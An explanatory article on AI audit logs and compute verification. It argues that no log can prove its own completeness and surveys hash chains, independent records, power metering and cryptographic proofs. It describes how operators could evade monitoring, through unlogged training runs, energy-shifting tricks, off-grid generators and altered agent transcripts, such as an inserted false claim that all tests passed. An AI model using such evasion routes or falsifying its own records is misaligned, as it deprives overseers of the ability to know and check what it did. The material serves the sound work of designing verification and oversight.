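# Why no one can prove that an AI system did no unlogged computation, and what can be guaranteed instead

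## What does it mean for an AI system's log to be complete?

A log is a record of events in an AI system that someone can consult later to check what happened. Logs matter most to people who did not observe the events themselves. For example, a regulator may want to know what an AI program did with a customer's money, or a government that has agreed to limit large training runs may want to know whether another government has kept to the limit. The *operator* runs the AI system and makes claims about it. The *verifier* is an outside party that checks those claims without taking the operator's word for them. Technical papers, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), call the operator the "prover", a term from computer security.

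Suppose an operator reports that a cluster of a thousand AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models, stood idle between 14:00 and 15:00. The log records one job that finished at 13:58 and another that started at 15:03, and nobody has changed or removed an entry since the system wrote it. A verifier who has only this log can't tell whether anything ran in between, because the log would look the same whether the chips did nothing for an hour or someone trained a model and the logging software wrote nothing about it.

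A log has *integrity* if no one has altered or removed its entries since they were written. It has *completeness* if it contains every event of a stated kind in a stated period. The idle cluster's log has integrity, but the verifier is asking about completeness. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that the auditing standard ISA 315 makes a related distinction between "occurrence" (the recorded events really happened) and completeness (every event is on record). To test occurrence, an auditor starts with a transaction in the books and looks for evidence that it happened. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from a source outside the books, such as a supplier's own invoices, and check that the books include each transaction.

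### What hash chains, signatures and commitments protect

The usual tools for protecting a log all rest on the cryptographic hash function. It turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. A *hash chain* uses these fingerprints to tie each entry to everything before it. If e₁, e₂, e₃ are the entries and h₀ is a fixed starting value, then

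hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one piece of data follows directly on the other. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives this form for a log of decisions about AI agents.

Suppose that an AI agent issues refunds for a shop and one morning writes three entries:

1. 09:00, 40 dollars to customer A
2. 09:05, 450 dollars to customer B
3. 09:12, 25 dollars to customer C

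The software computes h₁ from the first entry, h₂ from h₁ and the second entry, and h₃ from h₂ and the third. At 10:00 the operator sends h₃ to the verifier. That value is a *commitment*, which fixes the refunds without revealing them in readable form. Russ Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that someone who has handed over the hash of a file cannot later pass off a different file as the promised one.

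In the afternoon the operator changes 450 dollars to 45. This changes h₂, and therefore h₃, which depends on it. The operator can recompute both and present a consistent chain, but its last value will differ from the one the verifier has held since 10:00. Without that commitment, an operator who controls the whole file could rebuild the chain and the verifier could not detect the change.

Now suppose the agent also paid 900 dollars to customer D at 09:08, but its software wrote no entry for the payment. The three entries are unchanged, so their hashes are unchanged too, and h₃ still matches the verifier's copy. Numbering the entries would not reveal the omission, because the payment to D never received a number.

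A *digital signature* also shows who vouches for a record. The operator computes it with a secret key, anyone can check it with the matching public key, and the operator cannot later disown what it signed. Signing the three logged refunds would show who vouches for them, but the fourth would still be missing. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades the protection of agents' records from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to signatures. These grades measure integrity, so even a log with the highest grade can omit the payment to D.

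A hash chain gives weak protection to its newest entries, even if the goal is only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the hash chain alone exposed nine of them. It missed the edit to the final entry because no later entry depended on it. A hash chain also can't reveal that the end of a log has been lost by accident. Shaw set a database to confirm each write before it had reached the disk, then crashed it in five separate runs. Seven decisions that the system had already sent out vanished from the record, yet every chain still verified, because a chain remains valid when its last entries are missing. Frequent commitments reduce the number of recent entries that can be changed or lost undetected, but they don't help with an event that the system never recorded.

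*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) presents a scheme to protect a machine's log from an attacker who takes over the machine. Schneier and Kelsey observed that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants, so their scheme protects only the entries written before the takeover. When the verifier distrusts the operator itself, there are no such entries, because the operator has controlled the machine since the first one.

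In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a coding agent. They gave its control software a hash chain over its own record, then made the software write a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The additions show that integrity does not guarantee truth either, though the verifier can at least examine a false entry.

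### Actions, reasoning steps and workloads

How AI systems work determines what can be missing from a log. A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the chips multiply and add long arrays of numbers, and the intermediate results are the model's *activations*. Many models also write intermediate text before they answer, called the *chain of thought*, which an operator can save like any other text because it consists of ordinary tokens. An *AI agent* is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts by making *tool calls*, which are requests to other software to do things like send an email or query a database. All of this runs on AI chips as part of a *workload*, a job such as training a model or answering user requests. One Nvidia A100, now an old chip, has a published peak of 312 trillion operations a second on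 16-bit numbers, and large clusters have thousands of chips.

The most familiar kind of unlogged event is an action that an agent takes in the world. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, a firm's document agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log. The log passes verification and shows three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, a server that handles every outgoing message, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log did not cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record shows the discrepancy but not its cause. Similar omissions also happen in real systems. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* concerns a reported flaw, since fixed, that let an office assistant read files without leaving an audit entry.

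The gateway's log is useful because it is an *independent record*, one written by someone whom the operator and its AI system cannot control. Whether a record is independent depends on whom the verifier distrusts. If the verifier distrusts only the agent and the team that runs it, a gateway run by another department is enough. A regulator who distrusts the whole firm would prefer a record kept outside it, such as the log of the recipient's mail server or, for a payment, the bank's record.

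A step of reasoning inside a model is harder to detect from outside. Suppose an agent deciding whether to pay an invoice writes in its chain of thought that the amount matches the order. In its activations, the model may also have given weight to the supplier's name, but the log will contain only the sentence about the amount. Experts disagree about how much of the written reasoning belongs in a log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to capture reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave chain of thought out of their recorder because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and ownership problems, and model providers may forbid logging it. Where one company runs the agent and another supplies the model, the supplier may hold a second copy of the text. Dai and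 colleagues found that one provider's stored copy of every call matched their own outside record byte for byte. No outsider holds a comparable copy of the activations. The nearest substitute is recomputation, in which the verifier reruns the same model on the same input, but this works only for runs the verifier knows about.

The largest thing that can go unlogged is a whole workload, such as a training run during a supposedly idle hour. A large job can leave evidence outside the log because it draws power, gives off heat and needs people. Baker and colleagues list six sources of evidence: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The built-in features are the least independent of these because the chips sit in the operator's building.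 Other proposals place the recorder close to the chips or at the edge of the site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines a check in which the verifier first records the electrical signature of permitted jobs and later flags any departure from it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world and passes the verifier hashes of the traffic. Such a device would record results leaving the building but would miss a job that sent nothing out.

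### Complete with respect to what

A log can be complete for one of these kinds of event and nearly empty for another. For example, the entry "customer chat service, 13:00 to 17:00" may be enough to complete a list of workloads for that afternoon, but it records none of the emails that agents on the service sent. Completeness therefore has to be defined for a particular kind of event, period and set of machines. Let E(K, P, M) be the set of all events of kind K that took place in period P on machines M. A log L is complete for K, P and M if it has an entry for every event in E(K, P, M). The verifier can read L but has no separate list of the events in E(K, P, M) to check it against.

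The easiest mistake in describing what a log completely records is to name the wrong kind of event. Shaw tested a system that decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead and records each decision before answering. When the database was set to write to disk before confirming, the record included every answer that reached a client, across 13 kinds of deliberately injected fault. The record also held 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer and 4,548 that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. It was complete for the decisions clients received, but someone who read it as a list of actions would have counted calls that never ran and missed any call that bypassed the system.

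Coverage by channel works similarly. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, puts observers at five points, including tool calls, messages between agents and writes to memory. Each observer numbers what passes, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the sequence. This improves on the refund log, where the same software made the payment and wrote the entry. It applies only to channels that have an observer, and we still have to assume that no other channels exist.

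A claim that a log is complete needs to state the period it covers, because logs can fail for stretches of time. In the case by Zhao and colleagues, one email needs a permission that should be in a server's log, but the firm lost that log for the hour in question during a storage migration. No surviving record contains the permission, but someone may still have given it. The claim also needs to state which machines it covers, because a perfect log of one building doesn't record what happens in the next. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the search for undeclared computing into undeclared uses of clusters that the verifier knows about and clusters that the operator never declared. They also restrict the search to jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months. This restriction is a choice of K, and under it an unlogged hour on a thousand chips would not count as an omission.

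Once we specify the kind of event K, the period P and the machines M, "nothing else ran" is a universal negative, meaning that no event of kind K occurred on machines M during period P without being logged. A single authenticated counterexample refutes this claim, but no number of log entries can establish it, because each entry is evidence only of its own event. Under suitable assumptions, there is a short proof that no reading of the log can close this gap. A different kind of evidence can support the claim, namely a record that the operator cannot edit and in which any event of kind K would have to leave a mark.

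A power meter that the verifier trusts comes close to showing that an idle cluster did no unlogged computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that a single A100 with no declared work drew between 62.9 watts, when cold, and 96.2 watts, just after a heavy job. An idle cluster has all its capacity free for hidden work, but an hour of full-scale training would stand out, because a chip busy with training draws far more power and no legitimate job would explain it.

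An operator could hide some computation even on a chip declared idle, because the meter cannot distinguish between idle states that draw different amounts of power. Setting the declared work to zero in Kimpson and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit on hidden work of about a quarter of the chip's capacity. That figure assumes each hidden operation uses the least possible energy, which happens when the chip multiplies zeros and computes nothing useful. At the energy per operation they measured for a block of a real language model, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. The verifier could get stronger evidence by having the operator cut the power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses this option, which requires the verifier to account for backup generators as well as the mains supply. The evidence that nothing ran on those machines during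 that hour would then come from the lack of electricity, with little need for the log.

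## Why can a log not prove its own completeness?

A verifier who has only the idle cluster's log must give the same verdict whether the chips did nothing or ran an unlogged job, so any firm verdict will be wrong in one of those cases. Zhao and colleagues turned this observation into a short proof about AI agents and their actions. Such arguments are standard in the theory of distributed systems, which studies computers that exchange information only through messages. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains that the key step is to show that one computer receives the same messages in two different histories. The computer must then produce the same output in both, even if the right answers differ.

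### What the proof assumes

The proof concerns claims that every action of some kind met a stated policy. In the running example, the firm with the document agent states that a person approves every external email. Zhao and colleagues first rewrite this as a claim an auditor can check. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 must fall within a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved that permission beforehand. The relevant records are the agent's own log, a separate authorization server's log of the permissions it issues, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

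The proof then needs two assumptions and two definitions:

- The operator, here the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it did not take.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the operator cannot alter or forge their records.
- A *world* is one possible history of the period, including all the records, that fits these assumptions.
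- A *rule* is the auditor's procedure for getting from the records to a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The last of these means only that the records do not settle the matter. A rule is *sound* if it gives "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Most agents today write their own logs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts them with operating systems, in which the kernel, the system's protected core, writes the audit trail. An agent's transcript comes from the program the auditor wants to check, and the agent's tools can change the file. Dai and colleagues used language models to examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

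### Same records, different worlds

Lemma 1 concerns two worlds that give the auditor the same records. If the claim is true in one world and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. The proof takes three steps:

1. The rule uses only the records, and the records are the same, so the verdict is the same in both worlds.
2. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false.
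3. "Contradicted" would be wrong in the world where the claim is true, which leaves only "undecidable".

Corollary 1 applies this to missing actions. Suppose that in any world the agent could have taken one more action, in breach of the policy, without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported". In a world where the claim is false, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, consider a second world that differs by one extra email, which the agent sends without permission and the operator leaves out of its log. The operator's log is the same in both worlds, and so, by assumption, are the independent records. The claim is true in the first world and false in the second, so by Lemma 1 the verdict must be "undecidable".

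By Corollary 3, signatures, hash chains and outside commitments to the operator's entries don't change this result. Both worlds contain the same entries, so they also have the same hashes, signatures and commitments, all of which pass verification.

If a policy requires every action to have an entry in the log, then a breach of that policy is an unlogged action. If the agent could take an unlogged action without changing any independent record, no sound rule can support the claim that the log is complete.

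The two corollaries rely on the operator's freedom to omit an action, but not on the assumption that the operator invents nothing. Dropping that assumption only adds possible worlds, which makes the auditor's job harder. The soundness requirement matters much more, because an auditor who accepts occasional errors could still say "supported".

The log alone also doesn't help an auditor judge how likely it is that entries are missing. Suppose that before reading the log, the auditor thinks there is a one in ten chance that the agent sent a hidden email. If an honest operator and a dishonest one would hand over the same log, the auditor's estimate should still be one in ten after reading it. Any estimate of how many entries are missing needs evidence or assumptions from outside the log.

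### Three logged emails and four deliveries

In the firm's case, the agent's verified log lists three emails and the gateway lists four. An auditor who has only the agent's log cannot tell whether the agent sent three emails or four.

The gateway's log shows that a fourth email left the agent's account. But if a person used that account to send it, the agent's log could still be a complete record of what the agent did. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the fourth email as undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it. If that identifier pointed to the agent, the auditor could conclude that the agent's log was missing an entry.

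The same issue affects attempts to score a log's completeness. *Auditable Agents* proposes measuring the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. From the agent's log alone, the score for March would seem to be three out of three. If the agent sent the fourth email, the true score is three out of four, but the auditor can't learn that without the gateway.

A single email is enough to refute the firm's claim about approvals for the whole of March, even if the firm has lost every other record. On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The policy requires permission from the authorization server, which had issued none for that email.

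No single email can support the claim in the same way, because support requires evidence that covers every email the agent sent. For an email on 4 March, the server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged delivery to the approved recipient at 10:02:15, and the attachment's hash matched. These records establish that this one email complied. The auditor could match a hundred more and still not know whether the unmatched deliveries complied.

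Refuting a claim can also depend on a log being complete, though a different log. The email of 6 March breached the policy because it was sent without permission. To prove this, the auditor has to know that the server's log of permissions was complete for the relevant period. Refuting the claim that the agent's own log is complete is simpler. The auditor already has that log and can see that an email is missing from it, so the auditor needs only proof that the agent sent the email.

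### An experiment with a second record

*Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, is named after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did. In the 28 aider runs with false records, the agent used Claude Sonnet 5 to work on small programming tasks. Dai and colleagues falsified the records by altering the one function that adds the model's replies to the saved chat history. The altered function left out a reply in half of the runs and, in the other half, added a statement that the model had re-run all the tests and they had all passed.

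Meanwhile, a logging proxy, which is a program that passes messages between two others, recorded every request to the model and every reply. A separate monitor recorded which programs started and which files changed. Dai and colleagues compared this independent record with the agent's own. They classed text found only in the independent record as an omission and text found only in the agent's record as a fabrication.

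The comparison detected all 28 falsehoods that aider's own hash chain had missed, and it flagged none of 28 unaltered records from the same agent. Corollary 3 predicts that the chain would miss the omissions. The model of Zhao and colleagues does not cover the fabrications because it assumes that the operator never records something that did not happen. The fabrications show that this assumption can fail in practice.

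A careful reader of the agent's record would not have done much better on the omissions. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether each record was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did better on the added sentence, which Sonnet caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. That sentence reported a test run for which the record contained no output, which gave the models a reason for suspicion that a missing reply does not.

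Logs can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, unmodified and with GPT-5.5 as the model. Its saved records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls the model made, and the missing calls were spread over 19 of the 28 runs. Most were lost because the software rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, prompts the model to try again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection.

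The independent record can also miss alterations. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before collecting any records, and the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. One of the two misses changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The agent never sent that output to the model, so it never passed through the proxy. The 28-run experiment did not have this problem because every real reply from the model had to pass through the proxy before aider could omit it.

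### Computation that reaches no second writer

Someone else can record an email on its way to the recipient, but a computation can begin and end inside the operator's own machines. Zhao and colleagues proved their results for actions such as emails, and Dai and colleagues tested records of messages, tool calls and programs. Neither paper extends the proof to computation inside a machine, and doing so requires the further premise that a job could run on the operator's chips without changing any record outside the operator's control.

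In the earlier example, the cluster's log shows no jobs between 14:00 and 15:00. Suppose the verifier also has a trustworthy record of all network traffic that left the building. The chips may have done nothing for the hour, or the operator may have trained a model from 14:02 to 14:55 with software that writes no log entries, saved the model on a drive in the building and cleared the chips' memory. The log and the traffic record would be the same in both cases, so by Lemma 1, a verifier who follows a sound rule has to answer "undecidable" to the claim that nothing ran.

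An agent's chain of thought can be the same whether or not a supplier's name influenced a payment, and the activations that differed are overwritten when the chips reuse the memory.

Research on faulty machines in computer networks has reached a similar limit. *The Fault Detection Problem* gives a formal model of which faults other machines can detect. *TNIC* (2025) describes a protocol that detects misbehaviour only if it affects a message, directly or indirectly. *GeoShield* (2025) concludes that if a compromised machine behaves correctly as far as others can see, nobody can detect it without a trusted way to inspect its internal state. Its design ignores such machines, on the grounds that they do what correct machines would do and so cause the system no harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to hidden training, because the model saved on the drive affected nobody outside the building during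 that hour, but the operator can use it a month later.

### What a power meter adds

A hidden job changes any independent record that measures the chips' electricity use, so the premise that it leaves every such record unchanged is false if the verifier has one. Suppose the thousand chips are Nvidia H100s and the verifier has a meter on their power supply that the operator cannot control. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that an idle H100 draws 72.5 watts, while one solving a large mathematical problem draws about 695 watts. In the idle world, the chips use about 72 kilowatt-hours between 14:00 and 15:00. If they all draw about 695 watts for the 53 minutes of the hidden job, they use more than 600. The log is the same in both worlds, but the meter reading is more than eight times as high in the world with the hidden job.

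A smaller hidden job could escape notice. If the power draw of each of a thousand idle H100s varied as much as that of the idle A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the total could shift by 33 kilowatts, about as much as fifty busy chips would add. The meter readings would then support the claim that no job used a hundred chips at full power for the hour, but not that no chip computed anything.

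On a busy cluster, it is easier to construct an honest run and a cheating run with the same meter reading, and Kimpson and colleagues did this on a real A100. The energy a chip needs for a multiplication depends on the numbers involved, by a factor of nearly two at the extremes. In the honest run, the chip did its declared work with numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. In the cheating run, it did the same amount of declared work with numbers that take less and used the energy it saved for hidden work, so the total energy was the same. The hidden work came to between 19 and 41 per cent of what the chip could have done in that time at its declared number format. A verifier who sees only the total energy would have to return the same verdict on both runs.

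The timing of the power draw can distinguish some scenarios that the total power draw cannot. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the power draw a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Other jobs with a similar rhythm also trigger the alarm, so the verifier would still have to find out what had run.

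### Would numbering, commitments or a gateway close the gap?

Sequence numbers help if someone other than the operator issues them. Suppose a separate party runs the authorization server, which numbers each permission, and the gateway blocks any email without a numbered permission. The auditor can then get the count of used numbers from the server and check that each number appears in the log. This check covers only emails that go through the gateway.

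In Zhao and colleagues' example, nobody outside the firm holds a commitment, so the firm could have deleted the entry for the fourth email and rebuilt the chain. Zhao and colleagues call commitments held by an outside party checkpoints. Hourly checkpoints would expose the deletion if it happened after the next checkpoint, but by Corollary 3 they do not help detect an email that the agent never logged.

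An operator could also sign a statement that its log is complete. According to Shaw, the latest revision of one draft standard for agent audit trails adds such statements. An operator that has hidden an action can sign one as easily as an honest operator can. The signature may discourage lying, but the verifier still needs another way to find hidden actions.

A gateway that no email can bypass solves the problem for emails, because an extra email would change the gateway's log. Corollary 1 then no longer applies, and the auditor may be able to return "supported". But the claim that nothing can bypass the gateway is also a universal negative, and the gateway's log can't establish it, because an email that took another route would leave that log unchanged. This is why Zhao and colleagues say that an operator's records cannot show that no action bypassed every recorded path.

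Evidence that a log is complete has to come from how the system is built. Dai and colleagues repeated their 28 runs in a closed network environment whose only exit was the logging proxy. They first tried to reach the model provider by another route and failed, and the comparison then exposed all 28 falsehoods again. An inspector checking for a bypass has a finite set of connections and settings to examine, which is more manageable than searching for unknown events. But the inspection has to cover every route, and something has to prevent the operator from adding a new one afterwards. Network taps on a data centre's outside links would apply the same idea to a whole building.

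### Who vouches for the second writer?

The verifier also needs a reason to trust the independent record. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, whoever runs the test environment could rewrite that record. The model provider's matching copies guard against this, and they covered all 708 calls in 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues later added two agents that receive the model's replies as a stream. The provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls for one and 234 of 316 for the other, so about a quarter of those calls had no outside copy.

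Another record adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that when two agents on the same underlying system confirm each other, they provide only one opinion. If two recorders each miss one event in a hundred and fail independently, both miss only one event in ten thousand. But if both run on a server that the operator can switch off, the operator can make them both miss any event it chooses.

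Because energy is conserved, the electricity that enters a branch of the grid must equal the total that leaves it, apart from small losses. A meter upstream can therefore reveal a load that is missing from the meters downstream. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) proposes using this method to search for hidden AI computing. There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared readings at different levels of its network to estimate where the stolen power was going, and eventually reduced the annual theft by more than 80 per cent.

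An operator who tampered with the meter on its own cluster would therefore also have to falsify the utility's readings upstream. But Parshall's analysis excludes electricity generated off the grid. A generator on the operator's side of both meters could power a hidden job without changing either reading, and the verifier would have to inspect the site to rule out such a generator.

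## Do theorems about undecidability and cryptographic proofs settle the question?

Neither undecidability theorems nor cryptographic proofs can establish whether the idle cluster ran an unlogged job between 14:00 and 15:00. The two-worlds argument stops applying once the verifier has an independent record in which a hidden job would show up. Some writers on AI oversight cite a limit from the theory of computation, based on the halting problem and Rice's theorem, that seems more severe because it applies even to a verifier who can read every line of a program's code. Cryptography seems more promising, since an operator can now prove to an outsider that it carried out a stated computation correctly.

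### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to find a procedure that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, called D. Then someone could write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. G runs forever if D predicts that the program would stop, and stops if D predicts that it would run forever. So when G is given its own code, D's prediction about G is wrong.

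In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result to properties of the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that the theorem covers only this input-output behaviour. A procedure can easily decide some properties of a program's text, such as whether it describes a machine with at most 100 states.

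Whether a program does unlogged work is a question about what happens on the way to the output, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But the halting problem does, through a *reduction*, an argument that a solution to one problem would also solve another. Suppose a checker could read any program and decide whether it will ever start a job without logging it. To find out whether some program Q stops, we could give the checker this program:

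```
run Q and log every job it starts
start one more job without logging it
```

The second line runs only if Q stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the same construction with an unsafe action in place of the unlogged job.

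CSER was replying to *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which used the reduction to argue that no procedure could guarantee that a superintelligent machine will do no harm. Others have since applied Rice's theorem to AI agents. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent only accesses approved APIs" as an example of a claim that no analysis can decide for arbitrary programs (an API is an interface through which one program uses another). According to *The Two Boundaries* (2026), the theorem applies to nearly all agents, because developers write them in general-purpose languages such as Python.

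CSER's main objection is that the theorem rules out only a procedure that works for all programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), a draft of the original paper, had already dismissed restricted classes of programs as no help in containing a superintelligence, because such a machine could run any program as part of its work. CSER answered that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Fox (2024) raised a different objection, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait.

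*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the theorem for arbitrary models and proposes to avoid it by building only systems that are certain to stop. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this makes a single fixed system checkable in principle, though the check may be infeasible in practice, and that it doesn't guarantee what a self-modifying system will become. The worry about self-modification is fair for future AI systems, but it matters less when the verifier wants to know what one cluster did in one past hour.

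Restricting the class of programs also works in practice. Linux lets users add small programs to its core, but only if a checker called the eBPF verifier can prove them safe. The verifier therefore rejects some harmless programs. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. If a system is designed to send every action through one controlled boundary, whether a given action passes through it is decidable by construction.

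### Checking one finite hour

The halting problem is unsolvable because a program may run for any length of time. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program will perform a forbidden operation. If the program is limited to T steps, the gatekeeper can always find out by running it in isolation for T steps.

Pérez-Acle also proves that no checker can be right about every program and always be much faster than this. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers well before the time limit, the program has time to make that answer wrong, so a checker that is never wrong must take roughly the whole limit on that program. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer.

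A thousand A100 chips at their published peak can do about 10²¹ operations in an hour, which is a finite number. A verifier could replay that hour and check for unlogged jobs if it had a similar cluster, an exact copy of the chips' memory at the start of the hour, and all the data that entered the machines afterwards, and if the chips' arithmetic were exactly repeatable.

Pérez-Acle describes the gatekeeper's obstacle as "computational, not informational", because the gatekeeper has the code and knows the rule. The verifier of the idle cluster faces an informational obstacle instead. The amount of computation to check is finite, but the verifier doesn't know which program ran.

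Programs that defeat a short test also seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small random programs, of which 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden operation. Among the programs whose behaviour could be determined, a run of 128 steps exposed every one that performed it. But it's easy to write an exception. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture and remains unproved. An operator with something to hide has a reason to write programs like this, so the results for random programs are only mildly reassuring.

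### Two programs that always give the same answer

Suppose a firm's software adds up the lines of an invoice. Here are two programs that do it:

```
def A(lines):
    return sum(lines)

def B(lines):
    product = 1
    for x in lines:
        product = product * x
    return sum(lines)
```

For an invoice with lines of 120, 80 and 50 dollars, both programs return 250. Program B also multiplies the lines together, gets 480,000 and discards the result. The programs are different implementations of the same function. A verifier who sends in a million invoices will get the same totals from both, so the verifier cannot tell from the totals which program is running.

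The extra work could be much larger than three multiplications. Program B could train a language model before returning the total, which would still be 250. An output can sometimes show that someone did at least a certain amount of work. For example, finding a number whose hash starts with forty zero bits takes about a trillion attempts on average, so anyone who presents one probably made a great many attempts. But no output can show that someone did at most a certain amount of work, because a machine can always do more and throw the results away.

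The same gap exists inside a neural network. An engineer could add units to a model and set all their outgoing connections to zero. The units would process every input, but nothing they computed would reach the answer. Someone could find the zeros by reading the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not by only asking the model questions.

Pérez-Acle's definition of equivalent programs explicitly assumes that the observer sees neither the internal steps nor the clock. With a clock, the verifier might notice that program B is slower. The operator could hide the difference by delaying program A's answers or running program B on a faster machine, so timing helps only if the verifier also knows what hardware the operator is using. A power meter or a copy of the machine's memory could provide further evidence.

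A verifier who cares only about outputs still needs more than one run to answer some questions about an agent's reasoning. For example, whether a supplier's name influenced a payment depends on what the agent would have done with a different name. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a single record of a system's outward behaviour generally can't establish a property of this kind, though knowledge of the system's internals can help. The verifier could rerun the agent with the name changed and compare the payments. Matching payments would be evidence that the name didn't affect the decision, but the model might still have computed something from the name without using it.

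### What the verifier learns from a cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof of computation lets an operator convince a verifier that a stated computation gives a stated result. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the work. The proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing about the operator's private data beyond the truth of the statement. That statement has the form

there exist private values w such that R(x, w) = 1,

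where x is the information the verifier has and R is a check that both sides agreed on in advance. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for neural networks. The operator translates the computation into a huge set of equations, then shows that it knows values for all the intermediate results that satisfy every equation. An operator that tries to prove a false statement has only a tiny chance of success.

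In the invoice example, the operator gives the verifier a commitment to the three lines and announces a total of 250. The private values w are the lines, and R holds if they match the commitment and add up to 250. A valid proof establishes the total without revealing any line. An operator that ran program B has the same three lines and can produce an equally valid proof, because R does not involve the product.

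Adding the product to R would not help much, since the operator could also have done a third calculation. R would have to list everything the machine did, and the verifier would then need separate evidence that the list was complete. A proof of this kind also doesn't show where or when the work was done, so the operator could have added up the lines last week on a laptop.

A proof can include a negative claim about the stated computation, such as that a program never deleted a file in its first million steps. The claim covers only those steps, not any other program on the same machine.

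An agent's work often depends on answers from outside, such as a bank's reply or a laboratory result. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover all computations that rely on such answers, even if the verifier has plenty of time. Such proofs become possible if the outside source signs each answer. The signatures authenticate the answers that the stated computation used, but they don't reveal any question the agent asked outside that computation.

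### What operators can prove now, and at what cost

Proving that a model produced a given output has become much faster in some cases. Xia and colleagues list zkLLM, which takes just under 15 minutes on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. They also list a newer result from the vendor Attestable, which reports 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100.

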